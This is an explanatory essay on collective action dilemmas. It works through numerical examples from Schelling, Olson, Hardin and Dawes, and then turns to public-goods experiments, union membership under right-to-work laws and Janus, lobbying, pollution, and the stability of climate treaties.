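A coalition of k players is worthwhile for its members, but it isn't stable because each member would gain by leaving if the others stayed. The members therefore face their own collective action problem, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that they may resent the free riders outside. If k equals N, only a universal agreement is worthwhile.

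Schelling uses a whaling fleet to show how k can vary. If a lighthouse costs $60,000 and is worth $2,000 to each whaler, 30 whalers can break even by sharing the cost and 31 can gain, however many others use the light without paying. An agreement to limit the catch is different, because enough unrestrained whalers could undo its benefits. If the whale population could withstand at most ten unrestrained whalers, k would be N − 10.

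In Schelling's harbour, congestion sets in if more than 40 vessels operate at once, and owners can agree to operate only a third of the time. If k owners join, about k/3 of their vessels are out at any moment, along with the N − k vessels of the other owners. Setting the total equal to 40 gives

k = 1.5(N − 40).

Emergency equipment on ships might depend on proportions instead. The table assumes that carrying it becomes worthwhile when half of all vessels do so.

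| Problem | k with 100 vessels | k with 120 vessels |
|---|---|---|
| Lighthouse | 31 | 31 |
| Emergency equipment | 50 | 60 |
| Whaling limits | 90 | 110 |
| Harbour congestion | 90 | 120 |

If the harbour has twenty more owners, the number who must join rises by thirty, because each newcomer who stays out adds a whole vessel and each owner who joins removes only two-thirds of one. With more than 120 owners, the harbour would not clear even if every owner joined, and they would need a stricter rule. For the lighthouse, k could even fall as the fleet grows. If the risk of collision in a larger fleet raised the light's value to $3,000 per vessel, 21 whalers could pay for it and gain.

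The temptation to stay out also changes as a coalition grows. Each new member of the lighthouse coalition reduces the share the next one has to pay. When more whalers limit their catch, more whales are left for those who don't, provided that new ships cannot enter the industry.

So far all the players have been alike. If they differ in how much they are willing to give, a larger group may need fewer contributors, as Oliver and Marwell show with a $125 software package. If everyone is willing to give $5, it takes 25 people to buy it. If the amounts vary around an average of $5, with a standard deviation of $1, the 20 most generous people in a group of 100 can buy it. In a group of 10,000, 16 are enough, because more people are willing to give well above the average. But the example assumes that people will give these amounts, so it leaves out the temptation to let others pay.

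### When universal cooperation is not the best outcome

In one of Schelling's numerical examples, a minority can gain by cooperating, but the group does best if a few people defect. If x is the share of players who cooperate, his figures fit the formulas

cooperator's payoff: 4x − 1

defector's payoff: 8x.

With more than four players, defection is dominant. Everybody gets 3 if all cooperate and nothing if all defect. The table shows the payoffs for a group of 80.

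| Number who cooperate | Cooperator's payoff | Defector's payoff | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 0 | 2 | 1.50 |
| 40 | 1 | 4 | 2.50 |
| 70 | 2.50 | 7 | 3.06 |
| 80 | 3 | – | 3 |

The cooperators break even when they make up a quarter of the group and gain when there are more of them, so k is 21. The average payoff is

x(4x − 1) + (1 − x)8x = 7x − 4x²,

which is highest when x is seven-eighths. Condition (4) fails beyond that point. The best outcome for the group as a whole therefore has 70 cooperators and ten defectors.

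An early coalition can make it harder to recruit the rest. If 20 people commit themselves to cooperating, the other 60 get 2 each by defecting, so they would gain if they all joined and received 3. If 40 people commit themselves, the other 40 get 4 each by defecting and have no reason to join, even as a group. Defectors get 3 when the coalition reaches three-eighths of the population, so beyond that size the rest no longer gain by joining. Schelling observes that a coalition can be too large in this sense, although its members could still put pressure on the others by threatening to disband.

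Now suppose that the 80 people belong to two organisations of 40, each of which chooses for all its members. The payoffs per member are as follows.

| | Second organisation cooperates | Second organisation defects |
|---|---|---|
| **First organisation cooperates** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **First organisation defects** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

This is a game of Chicken. Each organisation has more than k members, so it gains by cooperating if the other defects, but it prefers to defect if the other cooperates. Schelling shows that with other payoff curves, two equal blocs might face a Prisoner's Dilemma or an assurance game, or cooperation might be dominant for both.

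If each organisation can divide its members between the two choices, in equilibrium each has half of them cooperate. The average payoff is then 2.50, less than the 3 they would get if everyone cooperated. An organisation that can commit first does better by having all its members defect. The other organisation's best reply is to have 30 of its 40 members cooperate. The first then gets 3 per member and the second about 1.13, and the overall average falls to 2.06.

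Vaccination is a real case in which it may be best if not everyone cooperates. Each vaccination carries a small risk, so the total harm from side effects rises in proportion to the number vaccinated, but the added protection for the public tapers off before everyone is vaccinated. Schelling (1973) cites a report that the United States had had no confirmed case of smallpox since 1949, while complications from the vaccine killed six to eight Americans a year.

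He asks what parents would choose if the health service announced that two-thirds of the population should be vaccinated and that, once they were, everyone else would be better off unvaccinated. Every family would want to be in the remaining third. The families could draw lots, and in some situations people can take turns or compensate those who cooperate. In the group of 80, the ten defectors could each pay about 3.94 into a fund for the 70 cooperators, leaving everybody with 3.06. This is only 2 per cent more than universal cooperation provides, so a simple rule that everyone must cooperate might be better after allowing for the cost of running the scheme.

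Changing the rule may be easier. If a limit of one deer a year leaves too many deer, hunters could be allowed four deer every three years, and the best outcome would no longer depend on some of them breaking the limit. The problem is harder if the total payoff is highest with fewer than k cooperators, because the cooperators would then be worse off than under universal defection unless the defectors compensated them.

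### Experiments with groups of different sizes

Early evidence seemed to support Olson. Hamburger, Guyer and Fox (1975), in *Group Size and Cooperation*, compared groups of three and seven in many-player versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma. They designed the payoffs so that players' choices had the same expected monetary value in both group sizes. The groups of three cooperated markedly more.

Later experimenters used the linear public goods game, where they could vary the number of players and the marginal per capita return separately. *Group Size Effects in Public Goods Provision* (Isaac and Walker, 1988) compared groups of four and ten, with returns to each member of 30 and 75 cents for each dollar contributed. People contributed more when the return was higher. Larger groups contributed no less than smaller ones at the same return, but they contributed less when the increase in size also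 lowered the return.

Isaac, Walker and Williams (1994), in *Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods*, extended the comparison to groups of 40 and 100. They ran 87 experiments with 1,908 participants, who divided tokens between a private and a group account over ten rounds. In most of the experiments, students made their choices over several weeks and earned up to three extra points on their course grade instead of cash, because a laboratory could not hold a hundred people and paying so many would have been expensive. The software treated anyone who missed a round as having contributed nothing.

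The groups of 40 and 100 provided the public good more efficiently than the groups of four and ten. *Group Size, Coordination, and the Effectiveness of the Punishment Mechanism*, summarizing these results, reports that the advantage appeared when the individual return was 30 cents, but that size had no significant effect at 75 cents. One reason may be that, at the same individual return, cooperation is worth far more to a large group. At 30 cents, a dollar contributed is worth $1.20 to a group of four and $30 to a group of 100, although the contributor loses 70 cents in both.

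That comparison leaves out the situation Olson had in mind, where each person's return is tiny. Weimann, Brosig-Koch and colleagues tested it in *The Logic of Collective Action Revisited* by linking laboratories at four German universities. The main experiments had 2,840 participants, in groups of 8, 60 or 100. In each of ten rounds, participants received €1.20 and decided how much of it to contribute. They were paid in cash. The table gives average contributions as a percentage of the €1.20 for the groups that played across the linked laboratories.

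| Group size | Return per euro to each member | Value per euro to the group | Round 1 | Round 10 | All rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | €0.25 | €2.00 | 41.8% | 12.6% | 26.9% |
| 60 | €0.02 | €1.20 | 26.3% | 2.8% | 11.1% |
| 60 | €0.04 | €2.40 | 35.6% | 7.5% | 20.2% |
| 100 | €0.02 | €2.00 | 32.1% | 3.7% | 13.4% |
| 100 | €0.04 | €4.00 | 39.1% | 7.7% | 22.8% |

Raising the return on each euro contributed from two cents to four increased average contributions by about nine percentage points, even though contributors still lost 96 cents per euro. Increasing the group size from 60 to 100 at the same return raised average contributions by two or three percentage points.

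Weimann and colleagues suggest that people contribute more when it is easier to see that everyone would gain from cooperation. They measure this by the difference between the actual return and 1/N, the return at which the group would only break even. The difference is 0.3 cents for 60 players with a return of two cents, and rises through 1.0, 2.3 and 3.0 cents in the other large groups to 12.5 cents in the groups of eight. Average contributions rise in the same order. Many explanations could fit five averages, but Weimann and colleagues then ran a second series of experiments to test this one, and report that it predicted behaviour better than the alternatives.

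They conclude that their results clearly contradict Olson. The results refute the prediction that people in large groups will contribute nothing when their own return is tiny. They give less support for lasting cooperation, since contributions in all the large groups had fallen below 8 per cent by the final round. The difference between the groups of eight and the groups of 100 with a return of four cents was not statistically significant, but with only eight groups of each kind, the test could easily have missed a modest effect.

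Outside the laboratory, the benefits and costs of cooperation usually change with group size. *Group Size and Collective Action*, a study of 21 villages in the Indian Himalayas that monitor their community forests, found that medium-sized villages were much more successful than small or large ones. This pattern could arise if small villages had too few households to share the fixed cost of a guard, while large ones found it harder to collect every household's share.

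## Unions and lobbies

Olson's main examples of large groups were trade unions and political lobbies. In 1973 the psychologist David Messick devised a game about whether to join a union, which Dawes shows to be another form of the game of fines. Each of N workers can join at a cost of c. If the union succeeds, every worker gets a benefit worth P, including those who didn't join. The chance of success equals the share of workers who join.

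With m members, the expected payoffs are

C(m) = mP/N − c

D(m) = mP/N.

One more member raises the chance of success by 1/N, which is worth P/N to that worker. Joining therefore pays only if P/N is greater than c, however many others have joined. Condition (1) holds when c is greater than P/N. Each worker has P − c if everyone joins and nothing if nobody does, so condition (2) holds when c is less than P. The workers face a dilemma if

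P/N < c < P.

Suppose success is worth $1,000 to each worker and joining costs $50.

| Workers | Value to a worker of the extra chance of success | Net result of joining |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $100.00 | +$50.00 |
| 20 | $50.00 | $0 |
| 21 | $47.62 | −$2.38 |
| 100 | $10.00 | −$40.00 |
| 1,000 | $1.00 | −$49.00 |

The dilemma arises when the number of workers, N, exceeds 20. No worker then gains by joining the union, although each would be $950 better off if they all joined.

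A union can make its members better off than they would be with no union, even if only a small minority of workers join. This happens when m/N is greater than c/P, which here is one twentieth. In a workforce of 1,000, a union with 51 members makes each of them $1 better off. The other 949 workers gain $51 each, and any member could gain another $49 by leaving.

These results depend on the chance of success rising evenly with membership. Messick also considered cases where it doesn't. A union that needs a fixed number of members to win is a threshold case, like the election.

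### How large unions survive

Olson argued that rational workers would not pay for a large union merely to get higher wages. The temptation to defect is even greater in a strike. Strikers usually lose all their pay, while anyone who keeps working may earn more than before because labour is scarce.

Large unions nevertheless existed, and Olson's main explanation was compulsion. In a closed shop the employer hires only union members, and in a union shop new employees have to join. According to Olson, about 95 per cent of unionised American workers had jobs where such rules, or sometimes the automatic deduction of dues, made membership very hard to avoid. By 1805 the shoemakers' union in New York already barred its members from working for anyone who employed non-members.

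Olson also found that membership grew fastest when unions were winning these rules. It rose from 447,000 to over two million between 1897 and 1904, while recorded strikes for union recognition rose from 140 a year to 748. He accepts that this timing is only suggestive, since unions might have called more strikes because they were growing.

Compulsory membership is one kind of selective incentive, a private reward or penalty that depends on whether the individual contributed. Unions have also used rewards. The Amalgamated Society of Engineers, which British workers founded in 1851, paid its members benefits when they were sick, unemployed or retired. Early American railway unions offered insurance at a time when accidents were so common that many companies would not insure railway workers. If a private benefit is worth s to a worker, joining pays when

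P/N + s > c.

In the workforce of 1,000, insurance worth a little over $49 would be enough to make a worker join, though the union's wage campaign alone would not. Olson thought such benefits attracted workers much less in the United States by the 1960s. By then the government and private companies offered insurance, and the law required a union to represent every worker in its bargaining unit fairly, including nonmembers.

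The Taft–Hartley Act of 1947 allowed a union shop only if a majority of eligible employees voted for one in a secret ballot. In the first four months, unions won all but four of 664 ballots, and more than 90 per cent of the employees voted in favour. Yet often fewer than 5 per cent of members attended union meetings. Olson saw no contradiction between the votes and the low attendance, because each worker gains if everybody supports the union and gains a little more by leaving the work to others.

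The ballots are good evidence for condition (2) because they show that most workers preferred a union that everyone paid for. They are weaker evidence for condition (1) because workers in an assurance game might also vote for a compulsory rule, as hockey players might vote to require helmets.

Olson concedes that compulsion cannot explain how unions began, because workers need an organisation before they can make anyone join it. He thinks the first unions survived because they were small. They appeared in trades with small workplaces, such as printing, shoemaking and building, and could then make membership compulsory and expand. Olson points out that coal miners, most of them unskilled, formed unions in small firms long before workers did in the giant factories, which counts against the usual explanation that skilled workers are easier to organise.

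### When workers can choose not to pay

Olson predicted that laws against compulsory membership, if enforced, "would bring about the death of trade unions". Such laws have since spread. The Taft–Hartley Act lets American states pass "right-to-work" laws, which forbid unions and employers to require workers to pay the union as a condition of employment. A union must still represent the workers who pay nothing.

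According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Union Members* (2026), unions represented 16.5 million American employees in 2025, of whom 14.7 million were members and 1.8 million (about 11 per cent) were not. The figures average eleven months because a government shutdown prevented the October survey. The percentage of non-members is a poor measure of free riding, because some non-members pay a fee in states that allow it, and some members might leave if they could stop paying.

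Changes in the law provide a better test. In the five years after a state adopted a right-to-work law, its unionisation rate fell by about 4 percentage points compared with states that never had one, according to NBER's *Impacts of Right-to-Work Laws on Unionization and Wages* (2022), a summary of research by Nicole Fortin, Thomas Lemieux and Neil Lloyd. Almost all of the effect came from construction, education and public administration, where unions had been strong and the rate fell by nearly 13 points. *What Are the Consequences of Right-to-Work for Union Membership?* (Murphy, 2023) also found a significant decline in five states. *The Short-Run Impact of Right-to-Work Policies* (Butler, 2024) put the overall loss of membership at only 1 point. The laws weaken unions, but far more slowly than Olson's prediction implies.

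It is less clear that workers who benefit from a union contract without paying are the main cause of the membership gap between states with and without right-to-work laws. *Right-to-Work Laws and Union Membership in the Public and Private Sectors*, from the Washington research centre CEPR, shows that counting these workers as members doesn't close the gap, because states with the laws have fewer unionised workplaces. Free riding might still matter indirectly, since a union that expects few workers to pay has less money for organising and less reason to try.

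Until June 2018, workers in many states who declined to join a public-sector union still had to pay it a fee, so leaving saved members only the difference between the fee and full dues. The Supreme Court's ruling that month in Janus v. AFSCME allowed them to leave and pay nothing.

Bagchi (2026) collected membership records from 17 state and 376 local governments for *The Impact of the United States Supreme Court's Ruling in Janus*. The number of dues-paying members fell by about 15 per cent in three years, with about three-fifths of the drop in the first year. Membership fell by about 22 per cent among state employees and 10 per cent among local ones. Part of the overall decline reflects a smaller workforce, but the drop was still about 14 per cent after adjusting for this.

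Lizzeri (2026), in *Janus-Faced Consequences of Ending Agency Fees*, reached a different result from household survey data. Lizzeri compared the places the ruling affected with 22 states where public employees already had the right not to pay. Free riding hardly changed for five years and then rose by about 3 percentage points. Bagchi's records probably show more accurately who pays, since people can misreport their membership in a survey, but Lizzeri's comparison group makes it easier to separate the ruling's effect from other trends.

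On either estimate, most members kept paying when they no longer had to. If condition (1) had held for all of them and they had acted on it, they would all have left. However, staying required no action, because employers went on deducting dues from members' pay. Members may also have valued the union's help with complaints against managers. So the ruling does not show how many people would sign up and pay for higher wages alone.

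Federal unions offer a less encouraging comparison, because they have long been unable to make anyone pay dues. In March 2025 President Trump removed union rights from employees of several agencies. Foley reports in *AFGE president says downsizing after Trump's order threatens the union's survival* that the American Federation of Government Employees lost over 200,000 dues payers, about two-thirds of its total. It must have had a little over 300,000 before the order. It represented 820,000 employees, according to WLS-AM's *Union representing federal workforce slashing staff* (2025), so most of them were not paying. These unions cannot bargain over pay for most of their members, so employees have less reason to join.

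Federal unions also relied heavily on automatic payment. The NTEU, another federal union, got nearly 85 per cent of its revenue from dues in 2024 and collected about 95 per cent of those dues through payroll deductions (Government Executive, 2026). When deductions stop, members have to arrange to pay, and inertia works against the union. But the 2025 order also took away bargaining rights, so the loss of members does not measure free riding alone. The same problem arises in Wisconsin, where Act 10 restricted bargaining and ended payroll deductions. Public-sector membership there has fallen by about 30 per cent, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Federal Union Contract Purge Draining Groups’ Resources*.

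Some European countries still have the kind of selective incentive that Olson thought was disappearing. In Belgium, Denmark, Finland and Sweden, unions help to run unemployment insurance, an arrangement called the Ghent system. In all four countries, a far larger share of workers belong to unions than in the United States, as Olson's theory would predict. But workers there can usually get the insurance without joining a union, so it is not a strict selective incentive. Norway also has high union membership, although its government runs the insurance.

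### Custom and solidarity

Many union members say they joined because it was the right thing to do, or because everyone at work belonged. Economists have turned the second reason into a theory of social custom, which Alison Booth applied to unions in 1985. In this theory, workers who don't join lose their colleagues' good opinion, and lose more of it where membership is common.

Suppose that 100 workers have the payoffs in Messick's game, so that joining costs a worker $40 more than it brings in. Suppose also that non-members lose reputation, which is equivalent to losing $60 if all the others belong, $30 if half do, and so on in proportion. A worker then does better by joining if more than two-thirds of the others are members. Condition (1) fails, and the workers are in an assurance game in which full membership and no membership are both equilibria. Two similar workplaces could therefore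 have very different levels of union membership because of their histories.

Bagchi found such a pattern. Membership fell much less among teachers, police officers and firefighters, who have a strong union tradition, than among other public employees. Olson could reply that these unions also provide valuable personal services, such as legal help for an officer accused of misconduct.

Solidarity, unlike custom, does not depend on what colleagues think. A new member in the workforce of 100 adds $10 to their own expected gains and $990 to everyone else's. Someone who values a dollar for a colleague at a little over 4 cents should therefore be willing to pay the $50, and 5 cents is enough in a workforce of any size. Very little concern for others can solve the problem if workers believe the union will benefit their colleagues.

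*Activism and Willingness to Help in Union Organizing* gives some support to this explanation. Among the American union members it studied, a favourable attitude to unions in general seemed to predict willingness to help with organising much better than belief in the union's practical benefits did. Since everyone in the sample already belonged to a union, the study offers little evidence about why other people don't join. It also measured willingness to help, which takes less effort than spending evenings recruiting.

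Olson allowed that strong emotions could sustain a union for a while, but doubted that many large unions could last without some coercion. The public sector is now a counterexample. Nobody can compel public employees to pay a union, yet 7.3 million of them, almost a third, were members in 2025, compared with 5.9 per cent of private sector employees, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The highest rate, 37.8 per cent, was in local government. But these unions grew under more favourable rules, so their survival does not show that workers could start such unions today.

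### An industry's output and its lobby

Firms have a similar problem when they want help from the government. Olson compares lobbying with deciding how much to produce. One firm among a thousand usually loses by cutting its output to raise the price. Similarly, a firm that pays for a campaign to win a tariff gets almost none of the benefit, and it gets the tariff anyway if others pay.

In a numerical example, a thousand farms each grow 100 tonnes of a crop at no cost and sell it for $10 a tonne. The price rises by 20 cents for every 1 per cent cut in total output. In the first case, each farm chooses whether to grow the full amount or cut its crop by a tenth. In the second, all the farms keep growing 100 tonnes, and each chooses whether to give $100 to a lobby. Each donation brings the industry $200, or 20 cents per farm.

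| What the farms do | Income per farm if cooperating means growing less | Income per farm if cooperating means paying the lobby |
|---|---|---|
| All cooperate | $1,080.00 | $1,100.00 |
| None cooperates | $1,000.00 | $1,000.00 |
| One cooperates alone | $900.18 for that farm | $900.20 for that farm |
| One defects alone | $1,199.80 for that farm | $1,199.80 for that farm |

Both decisions meet conditions (1) and (2). A farm loses about $100 by cooperating alone and gains about $100 or more by defecting alone, though every farm prefers universal cooperation to universal defection.

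Olson rejects the objection that a rational farmer will pay for the lobby because he knows that if he doesn't, the others won't either and it will fail. He argues that the same reasoning would keep competitive prices as high as a monopolist's, because each firm would expect the others to raise their output if it raised its own. In practice prices fall, because nobody responds to one producer among a thousand.

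### Lobbies as by-products

Large lobbies exist all the same, and Olson explains them as by-products of organisations that people join for other reasons. A purely political organisation in a democracy can't force people to join, and it can offer them only changes in the law that benefit members and non-members alike. An organisation that also bargains with employers, or sells insurance or technical journals, can spend part of its income on lobbying.

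Olson's best example is the American Medical Association. Doctors who belonged to their local medical society had colleagues ready to testify for them if a patient sued, and they paid less for malpractice insurance. The Association also published a widely read medical journal, which 89 per cent of doctors in one Michigan survey received. University professors had no lobby of comparable strength, and Olson thought this was largely because separate learned societies published their journals and ran their conferences. The professors' political association offered little that they could not get without joining.

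The private benefit has to raise enough money to pay for the lobbying. Suppose insurance and a journal cost an association $90 a year per member and are worth $150 to a doctor. If the association charges $140, the doctor gains $10 by joining and the association has $50 left for lobbying. But a company that did no lobbying could sell the same package for $90 and take all the members. Olson recognises that an organisation in a perfectly competitive market would have no surplus to spend. His theory therefore requires an advantage that rivals cannot copy, such as the willingness of local doctors to give evidence for one another.

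If people join for the insurance, their membership is weak evidence that they support the lobby. Olson suggests that this is why some organisations take political positions that many of their members dislike.

A more serious objection is that the theory explains how a lobby lasts but not how it begins. Somebody has to set up the association, attract its first members and build the advantage that keeps them, and a large group with no organisation has no services to sell. An entrepreneur might start a profitable insurance business, but would have no obvious reason to spend the profits on lobbying for everybody else. Olson suggests that political work can help the business by winning it lower taxes or a good name. He traces unions back to small groups that later grew. But he doesn't give a general account of how large lobbies start, and such an account may need to include solidarity or an unusually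 committed founder.

Many business lobbies never faced this obstacle, because their industries had few firms. In the late 1940s, 825 of the 1,247 organisations (excluding Indian tribes) that filed reports under American lobbying laws represented business. Of 421 trade associations in metal products, 153 had fewer than 20 members. In almost half of all trade associations, a handful of members paid nearly half the costs. Some of these industries may be privileged groups in Olson's sense, for which condition (1) fails. Condition (2) can also fail, because a manufacturer that imports its parts may prefer no lobby to one that wins a tariff on them.

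Large groups can also lobby successfully. Farmers in rich countries have kept generous subsidies despite being numerous and scattered. Olson attributes the strength of American farm lobbies to the cooperatives and government agencies through which they recruit. The National Association of Realtors, which has more than a million members, has been one of the biggest spenders on lobbying in Washington in recent years. The by-product theory fits this case well, because estate agents have often had to join to use the local database of homes for sale.

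### Cooperation that harms outsiders

When the thousand farms all cut their crops by a tenth, they gain $80,000 between them, but their customers lose about $190,000. The customers pay an extra $2 on each of the 90,000 tonnes they still buy, and they go without 10,000 tonnes that they would have bought at the old price. Condition (4) holds for the farms, since each additional cooperator raises their total income, but that total leaves out losses to anyone outside the game.

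The customers also face a dilemma. If there are 100,000 of them, each loses only $1.90, so none has much reason to pay for a campaign against the farms. A tariff creates the same imbalance. Olson notes that it is a public good for the industry and that removing it would be a public good for the product's consumers. The small group is more likely to get its way, even when the large group has more at stake.

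Unions can also harm non-members. Olson observes that employers tend to want fewer workers when wages rise, so a successful union may make it harder for others to find a job. The payoffs in Messick's game can be used to determine whether members face a dilemma, but not whether their gains justify this harm.

Governments sometimes prefer to keep a group in its dilemma. A court that refuses to enforce a price-fixing agreement leaves each firm free to undercut the others. A prosecutor who offers leniency to the first firm to confess gives the members of a cartel the same choice as the two bank robbers.

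## Pollution and overpopulation

Workers who join a union pay towards something everybody gets. With pollution and overgrazing, people gain by doing something that harms everybody, so they cooperate by not doing it. The herdsmen in Garrett Hardin's 1968 article, who share a pasture open to all, would cooperate by not adding cattle. Hardin thinks such a pasture may come to no harm for centuries while war, poaching and disease keep down the numbers of people and animals. Once the land is full, every extra animal leaves less grass for the rest, but each herdsman still gains by adding more.

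### The pasture in numbers

Hardin took the pasture example from the economist William Forster Lloyd, who had used it in an 1833 lecture on population. In Hardin's version, an extra animal is worth nearly +1 to its owner, who bears only a fraction of the loss of −1. Dawes points out that these figures do not produce a dilemma, because the total loss has to be greater than the owner's gain. If an extra animal brings its owner 1 and the herdsmen lose 1 between them, the group has no net loss, and if each herdsman adds an animal, they all end up where they started.

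Dawes offers figures of his own. Each farmer has one 1,000-pound bull, and every extra bull takes 100 pounds off each animal on the pasture. Dawes has ten farmers, but suppose first that there are six, and that each can add one bull at most. If k of the others add a bull, a farmer who doesn't is left with one animal of 1,000 − 100k pounds. A farmer who does has two animals, each 100 pounds lighter than that. The gain from adding a bull is therefore

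2[1,000 − 100(k + 1)] − (1,000 − 100k) = 800 − 100k.

With six farmers, k is never more than 5, so adding a bull always gains at least 300 pounds.

| Extra bulls | Weight of each bull | Farmer with one bull | Farmer with two bulls | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | – | 6,000 |
| 1 | 900 | 900 | 1,800 | 6,300 |
| 2 | 800 | 800 | 1,600 | 6,400 |
| 3 | 700 | 700 | 1,400 | 6,300 |
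| 4 | 600 | 600 | 1,200 | 6,000 |
| 5 | 500 | 500 | 1,000 | 5,500 |
| 6 | 400 | – | 800 | 4,800 |

Conditions (1) and (2) hold, because adding a bull is dominant for each farmer, yet if all six add one, each ends up with 800 pounds instead of 1,000. Condition (4) fails because the first two extra bulls raise the total. Keeping eight bulls would produce 400 pounds more beef than limiting each farmer to one, and sharing the proceeds equally would give each farmer the value of about 1,067 pounds.

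With ten farmers, each extra bull reduces the total weight, the first from 10,000 pounds to 9,900, so condition (4) is no longer a problem. Dawes concludes that if all ten follow the same reasoning they will end up with nothing. Ten extra bulls would indeed reduce every animal's weight to zero, but the farmers have no reason to go that far. Once eight have added a bull, a ninth gains nothing by doing the same, and once nine have, the last would rather keep one bull of 100 pounds than own two that weigh nothing. Condition (1) therefore fails, and the game is a form of Chicken in which eight or nine farmers add a bull. If eight do, they have 400 pounds each and the other two have 200, still much less than the original 1,000.

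Hardin writes that each herdsman, free to add as many animals as he likes, must increase his herd "without limit". On Dawes's figures this is wrong too. When the six farmers have two bulls each, a farmer who buys a third goes from 800 pounds to 900. There are then 13 bulls of 300 pounds each, and a farmer with two has 600 pounds whether or not he buys another. If he does, nobody gains by adding a fifteenth. The herd therefore stops growing at 13 or 14 bulls, with a total weight of 3,900 or 2,800 pounds. The farmers have wasted a large part of the pasture's value, but not all of it.

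Newcomers would do more damage. An outsider with no animals on the pasture loses nothing when other people's cattle get thinner, so adding a bull is worthwhile as long as it will weigh anything. If anyone may come, the herd grows to 15 bulls of 100 pounds each, because a sixteenth would reduce every bull's weight to zero. Hardin's conclusion thus depends heavily on his assumption that the pasture is "open to all", and less on the selfishness of the herdsmen already there.

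### Cars

Dawes's main example of pollution fits the definition better. He asks what would happen if drivers could decide for themselves whether to buy anti-pollution devices for their cars. A driver who doesn't buy one keeps the money, while everybody breathes the exhaust. One car makes no appreciable difference to the air, whether all the other drivers buy the device or none do.

Suppose a city has 100,000 drivers and the device costs $200. Without it, a car does half a cent's worth of harm to each driver, or $500 in all. A driver who buys the device gets half a cent's worth of cleaner air for $200, but if everyone buys one, each driver gets $500 worth for the same $200. The payoff lines are parallel if each dirty car does the same harm regardless of how many others there are, which is roughly true over a moderate range. Unlike an extra bull, a dirty car does not become less useful to its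 owner when other people have one too.

American drivers never faced quite the choice Dawes imagined, because regulation led manufacturers to fit catalytic converters to most new cars from the 1975 model year. But owners can remove the equipment. In 2020 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that owners had done so on more than 550,000 diesel pickup trucks in about a decade, or some 15 per cent of those sold with it. Many had paid a garage to do it, to get more power or save on fuel and repairs. This is unusually direct evidence for condition (1), since these owners chose the dirty option while most other trucks were clean. It does not show what the other 85 per cent wanted, since they may have feared a fine or the loss of their warranty, or may not have thought about it.

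### Countries and greenhouse gases

With greenhouse gases, the players are usually countries, because governments set energy policy and sign treaties. Countries are much less alike than Dawes's drivers. China produces 32 per cent of the world's fossil carbon dioxide, according to the Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026), while dozens of small states produce almost none. The countries that suffer most from heat and flooding are often not the ones that burn the most fuel. A large oil exporter might even prefer universal inaction to universal cuts, and condition (2) would then fail for that country, as it does for a heavy polluter.

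A country can gain from some cuts in its emissions even if no other country makes any. Suppose that a tonne of carbon dioxide does $200 of damage worldwide. A country that suffers a tenth of this damage saves itself $20 for every tonne it doesn't emit, so it gains from any cut that costs less than $20 a tonne. A country that suffers a thousandth of the damage saves only 20 cents a tonne. The world would gain from every cut that costs less than $200 a tonne. Doing nothing is therefore not a dominant choice for the first country, which faces the dilemma only over cuts that cost between $20 and $200 a tonne.

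More cuts in emissions now pay for themselves because solar panels and batteries have become cheaper. The Global Carbon Project finds that solar and wind power and electric vehicles now meet two-thirds of the growth in the world's demand for energy, and that half of the emissions they avoid are in China. A country that builds solar farms because they are cheaper than coal, or to reduce soot in its cities, benefits everyone else without making any sacrifice. The model's only prediction about such cuts is that countries will make them anyway, out of self-interest.

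For some pollutants, a country gains by cutting emissions even if no other country does. The Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the controls in the 1987 Montreal Protocol on gases that destroy the ozone layer would cost the United States $21 billion. The benefits to Americans, mainly fewer deaths from skin cancer, would be worth about $1.4 trillion if the United States acted alone and $3.6 trillion if other countries joined in. On these figures the United States was not in a Prisoner's Dilemma, so the Protocol's success is weak evidence that countries can overcome one.

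### How many countries will join a treaty

No higher authority will enforce a contract between countries, so economists ask which treaties would last if every country were free to leave. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (2026) sets out the usual test, in which a treaty is internally stable if no member would do better by leaving and externally stable if no outsider would do better by joining.

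In the simplest version, all countries are identical. Suppose there are ten, every country gains $1 billion from each unit of pollution cut anywhere, and cutting q units costs a country q²/2 billion dollars. A country acting alone cuts one unit, because a second would cost it more than the $1 billion it would gain. Members of a treaty count the benefit to all members, so in a treaty of four, each cuts four units.

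| Members of the treaty | Units cut by each member | Net gain to a member ($ billion) | Net gain to an outsider ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 9.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 10.0 | 11.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 11.5 | 15.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 14.0 | 21.5 |
| 9 | 9 | 41.5 | 81.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 50.0 | – |

A member of a four-country treaty gets $14 billion but would get $15.5 billion as an outsider to a treaty of three, so it leaves. Leaving saves it $7.5 billion in costs and loses it only $6 billion in benefits, even though the remaining members also cut less. A member of a three-country treaty gets $11.5 billion whether it stays or leaves, so it has no reason to leave. The only stable treaties have two or three members, as *Testing the free-rider hypothesis in climate policy* (2022) confirms for this type of model. The result doesn't depend on there being ten countries and would be the same with 200.

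*Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) reached a similarly gloomy conclusion with two other models, in which treaties achieve little when many countries share a resource. *A Theory of International Co-operation* (Barrett, 1998) then examined the question in a linear N-person Prisoner's Dilemma. In this game, the number of countries that can sustain full cooperation ranges from fewer than three to well over 200, depending on the problem.

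To see why, suppose that each of 200 countries chooses whether to cut its emissions, and that each country's cut is worth $1 billion to every country. If a cut costs $2.5 billion, a treaty benefits its members only if at least three countries join. If three join, they will stay, because if one left, the other two would lose money by cutting and would stop too. But nobody else will join, since an outsider already gets $3 billion without cutting and would get only $1.5 billion as a fourth member. Each of the three gains $0.5 billion, whereas universal cooperation would bring every country $197.5 billion. If a cut instead costs $199.5 billion, a treaty benefits its members only if all 200 countries join, so none will leave. Each again gains $0.5 billion, but that is now the most that any treaty could bring them. A treaty that everyone joins can thus be a sign that countries had little to gain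 from cooperating.

Differences among countries change the prediction but don't make it much more hopeful. In the 2022 paper's model, where people everywhere benefit equally, a country joins a treaty only if the other members' combined population is no more than twice its own. China and India, with about 1.4 billion people each, would join a treaty with each other. The United States, with some 340 million, would stay out of any treaty whose other members had more than 680 million people in total. According to the 2026 paper, Pavlova and de Zeeuw had earlier found that large coalitions can be stable if countries differ in both costs and damages, but only if the coalitions include countries that contribute little.

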